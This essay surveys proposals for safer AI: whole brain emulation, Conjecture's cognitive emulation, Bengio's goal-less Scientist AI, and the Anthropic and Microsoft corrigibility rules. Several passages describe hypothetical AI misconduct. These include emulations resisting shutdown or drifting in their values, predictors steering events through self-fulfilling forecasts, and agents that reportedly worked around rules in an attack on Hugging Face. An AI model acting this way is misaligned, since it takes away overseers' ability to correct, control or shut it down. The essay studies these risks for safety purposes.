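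To make a whole brain emulation, researchers would preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into very thin slices or swell the tissue, and photograph it in enough detail to trace its wiring. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) puts the human total at 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. It estimates that one current electron microscope would need about 190,000 years to image them all. With a faster optical method, 16,000 microscopes might do it in one year.

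Besides the wiring, researchers need the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change with experience. They know the rules for quick responses fairly well, but not those for change over hours and days. A model without the rules for these slower changes might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes, but it can't form memories.

These slower rules matter most for whether a copy keeps its values. The same memo suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong rules might resemble the original person after long-term drug use, with altered emotions and personality. Such a copy could at first answer every question about its values correctly, then gradually come to want something else.

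In 2026 the field was still working mainly on worms and flies. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the company Eon Systems connected a model of a fruit fly's 139,255 neurons to a simulated body in March. The simulated fly walked and groomed itself but could not form memories. In September, Januszewski and Jain presented a map of a male fly's brain and central nervous system in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (2026).

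Nobody had yet mapped a whole mouse brain at this level of detail. Carboncopies, an organization that promotes brain emulation, says no validated working model of any brain exists, even for animals with a few hundred neurons.

Some projects try to model people directly. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a plan to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and reports doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. Even if such a model predicted brain activity well, it would be a simulation unless it also reproduced the causes of that activity.

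In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons guesses that the first convincing mouse emulation could cost about $1 billion and arrive in the 2030s. A human emulation might cost tens of billions and arrive by the late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years after that. According to the 2026 memo, general AI will probably come first. The memo also estimates that one human emulation would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run, and describes the safety case for emulation as weak.

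A brain emulation project that got only partway could make matters worse. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers would find it much easier to extract some of the brain's abilities than to copy a whole person. AI developers could then use the brain's learning methods without its social drives, the combination that worries Byrnes.

### Why human motives may be the wrong ones to copy

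A faithful emulation of a person would have human faults as well as human kindness. People seek power and status, lie when it suits them, and nearly always resist being killed. An emulation might regard shutdown as death and try to prevent it for the same reasons the person would try to avoid dying. Any AI with a long-term goal has some reason to stay switched on, but a human-like one might also fear shutdown itself, apart from its effect on that goal.

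People also developed their habits of cooperation among others of roughly equal power. A copy that could think faster than anyone, duplicate itself and rewrite its own mind would be in a situation no human has faced. The good character of the person it was copied from would be some evidence of how it would behave, but not enough to trust it with the world. Byrnes accepts that emulations would share some of the problems of his own proposal, particularly those caused by unequal power and new technology.

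Competition could make these faults worse. *Two paths forward* predicts that in a world with many brain-like AIs, there would be pressure to replace generous ones with more selfish and ruthless ones.

Altering an AI or switching it off becomes harder to justify the more the AI resembles a person. Byrnes thinks brain-like AI would be conscious even if its makers tried to avoid this, and expects many people to care about its welfare whether or not it is conscious. Their concern might be justified, but it could delay the shutdown of a dangerous system.

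Carlsmith argues that an AI's motives need only lead to safe behavior. If so, some inhuman traits, such as not minding being switched off, are improvements. Human motives are easier for people to predict, but that advantage is smallest when an AI has power that no person has had.

Designers might therefore want to copy only some human traits. Byrnes thinks this is partly possible, because the brain circuits behind compassion and spite seem to be separable, but he warns that other good and bad drives may not be. Nobody knows whether a system could care about others as humans do without also becoming attached to its own life.

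### Reasoning in steps that people can follow

In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, a London AI company, proposed copying how people reason instead of what they want. *Cognitive Emulation* describes AI that would solve problems in roughly the way people do, with human strengths and limits, but without physically copying the brain. Developers would break a task into steps that people could understand and check, and would confine any opaque neural network to small parts of the system.

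If an AI does the accounts in the steps a human accountant would use, adding up invoices, comparing the total with the bank statement and listing any differences, a person can check each step and find the one that went wrong. That isn't possible with a single large network that reads all the documents and outputs only a verdict that the accounts are in order. People would also know roughly what the step-by-step system could do, because it would be limited to methods they understood.

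The main difficulty is that many human skills can't be written down as steps. An experienced auditor may notice that an invoice looks wrong before being able to explain why. Designers can use a neural network to supply that judgment, but then an important part of the work is again hard to check. If they leave the judgment out, the system will miss things that a less restricted rival would catch.

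In December 2024, Conjecture published a roadmap that developed the idea into "cognitive software", which people would write and inspect much like ordinary programs. The leading developers instead relied on large networks trained on results.

The written reasoning of today's models looks a little like what Conjecture wanted, but it doesn't provide the same assurance, because the steps people read are not always the ones that produced the answer.

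### A scientist with no goals

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and colleagues propose building AI without goals of its own. Their 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world but not try to change it. One part of the system would produce theories to explain the available data. Another would use those theories to answer questions and estimate how uncertain the answers are.

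The system would not commit itself to its favorite theory. It would average over all the plausible ones:

probability of an answer = sum over theories of *P*(theory given the data) × *P*(answer given the theory)

Suppose an AI agent at a chemical plant wants to open a valve. Under one theory of how the plant works, which has a 70 percent chance of being right, opening the valve has a 0.1 percent chance of causing an explosion. Under a rival theory, which has a 30 percent chance of being right, the risk is 10 percent. The weighted average is 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 3 percent. If the plant allows only actions with a risk below 1 percent, the Scientist AI would block this one, while a system that relied only on the more likely theory would allow it.

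Bengio and colleagues suggest using the system in this way for scientific research and as a guardrail for AI agents. It would also learn from human text differently from an ordinary language model. If someone writes that a medicine is safe, the system should treat this as evidence about what the person wrote, and look for an explanation of why they wrote it. The person might know it is safe, be mistaken, or be selling the medicine. A Scientist AI could therefore learn how people deceive one another without learning to deceive people itself.

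But a good predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Someone could ask which of 1,000 plans is most likely to make a company rich, carry out the top-ranked plan, report what happened and ask again. The predictor would still have no goals, but the whole process would act as an agent with the goal of making money. Bengio's proposal therefore needs limits on who can use the predictor and what they can connect it to.

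Predictions can also change what they predict. If a trusted system forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make the forecast true. A system that learned to favor self-fulfilling forecasts would in effect be steering events. Bengio and colleagues want to prevent this by training the system to predict what would happen if nobody acted on its answer.

Byrnes objects more broadly that an AI with no preferences about the future would not achieve much, and that a less careful company would soon build one with them. This seems too strong for a Scientist AI used as a guardrail, which could be valuable without achieving anything by itself. But the guardrail would also need to be very capable, because the agent it checks might be searching for a dangerous plan that it would miss. It might also need to choose experiments to improve its theories, which is already a form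 of action.

In June 2025, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop the idea, with about $30 million in funding. It planned to demonstrate the method on openly available models first, then seek money to train a system as large as the leading ones. In January 2026, Bengio told *Fortune* that his research had made him much more optimistic about a technical solution. This is encouraging because he had been among the most worried researchers in the field, but a founder's optimism is much weaker evidence than a demonstration that the guardrail works against a capable agent.

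### Humane, but willing to be switched off

Developers today are trying to combine human and inhuman traits in one model. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude describes a character that is honest, thoughtful and caring, much like a very good person. Under the constitution, Claude should also not undermine people's ability to correct, retrain or shut it down, and for now this takes priority over its own ethical judgment. Claude may object openly, but it should not lie or sabotage the work to get its way.

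Anthropic also hopes that Claude will think afresh about what memory, continuity or being switched off mean for something that is not a person, rather than assume that human fears apply to it. Few people would be at ease with an employer who could rewrite their character overnight, so a language model's training text will contain few human characters who would be. If the persona selection model is right, developers may therefore have to supply examples of AI characters with this attitude.

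Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct ranks human control above a model's capability, its autonomy and the completion of its task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). Under the draft, a model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task if it can only succeed by working around the rules. The agents that attacked Hugging Face instead worked around the rules to pursue their task. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so nobody knew whether a model trained on it would behave any better.

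Both companies are asking for traits that can conflict. Suppose a model is helping someone through a medical emergency when an authorized person orders it to stop, and it believes the order is a mistake. A caring person might well ignore the order, but the model should explain the danger and then stop. Training it to care more about the patient makes stopping harder, while training it to obey without hesitation means it will also obey when the order is wrong. Developers could test this by raising the stakes for the patient and checking whether the model still stops and whether it still warns anyone first.
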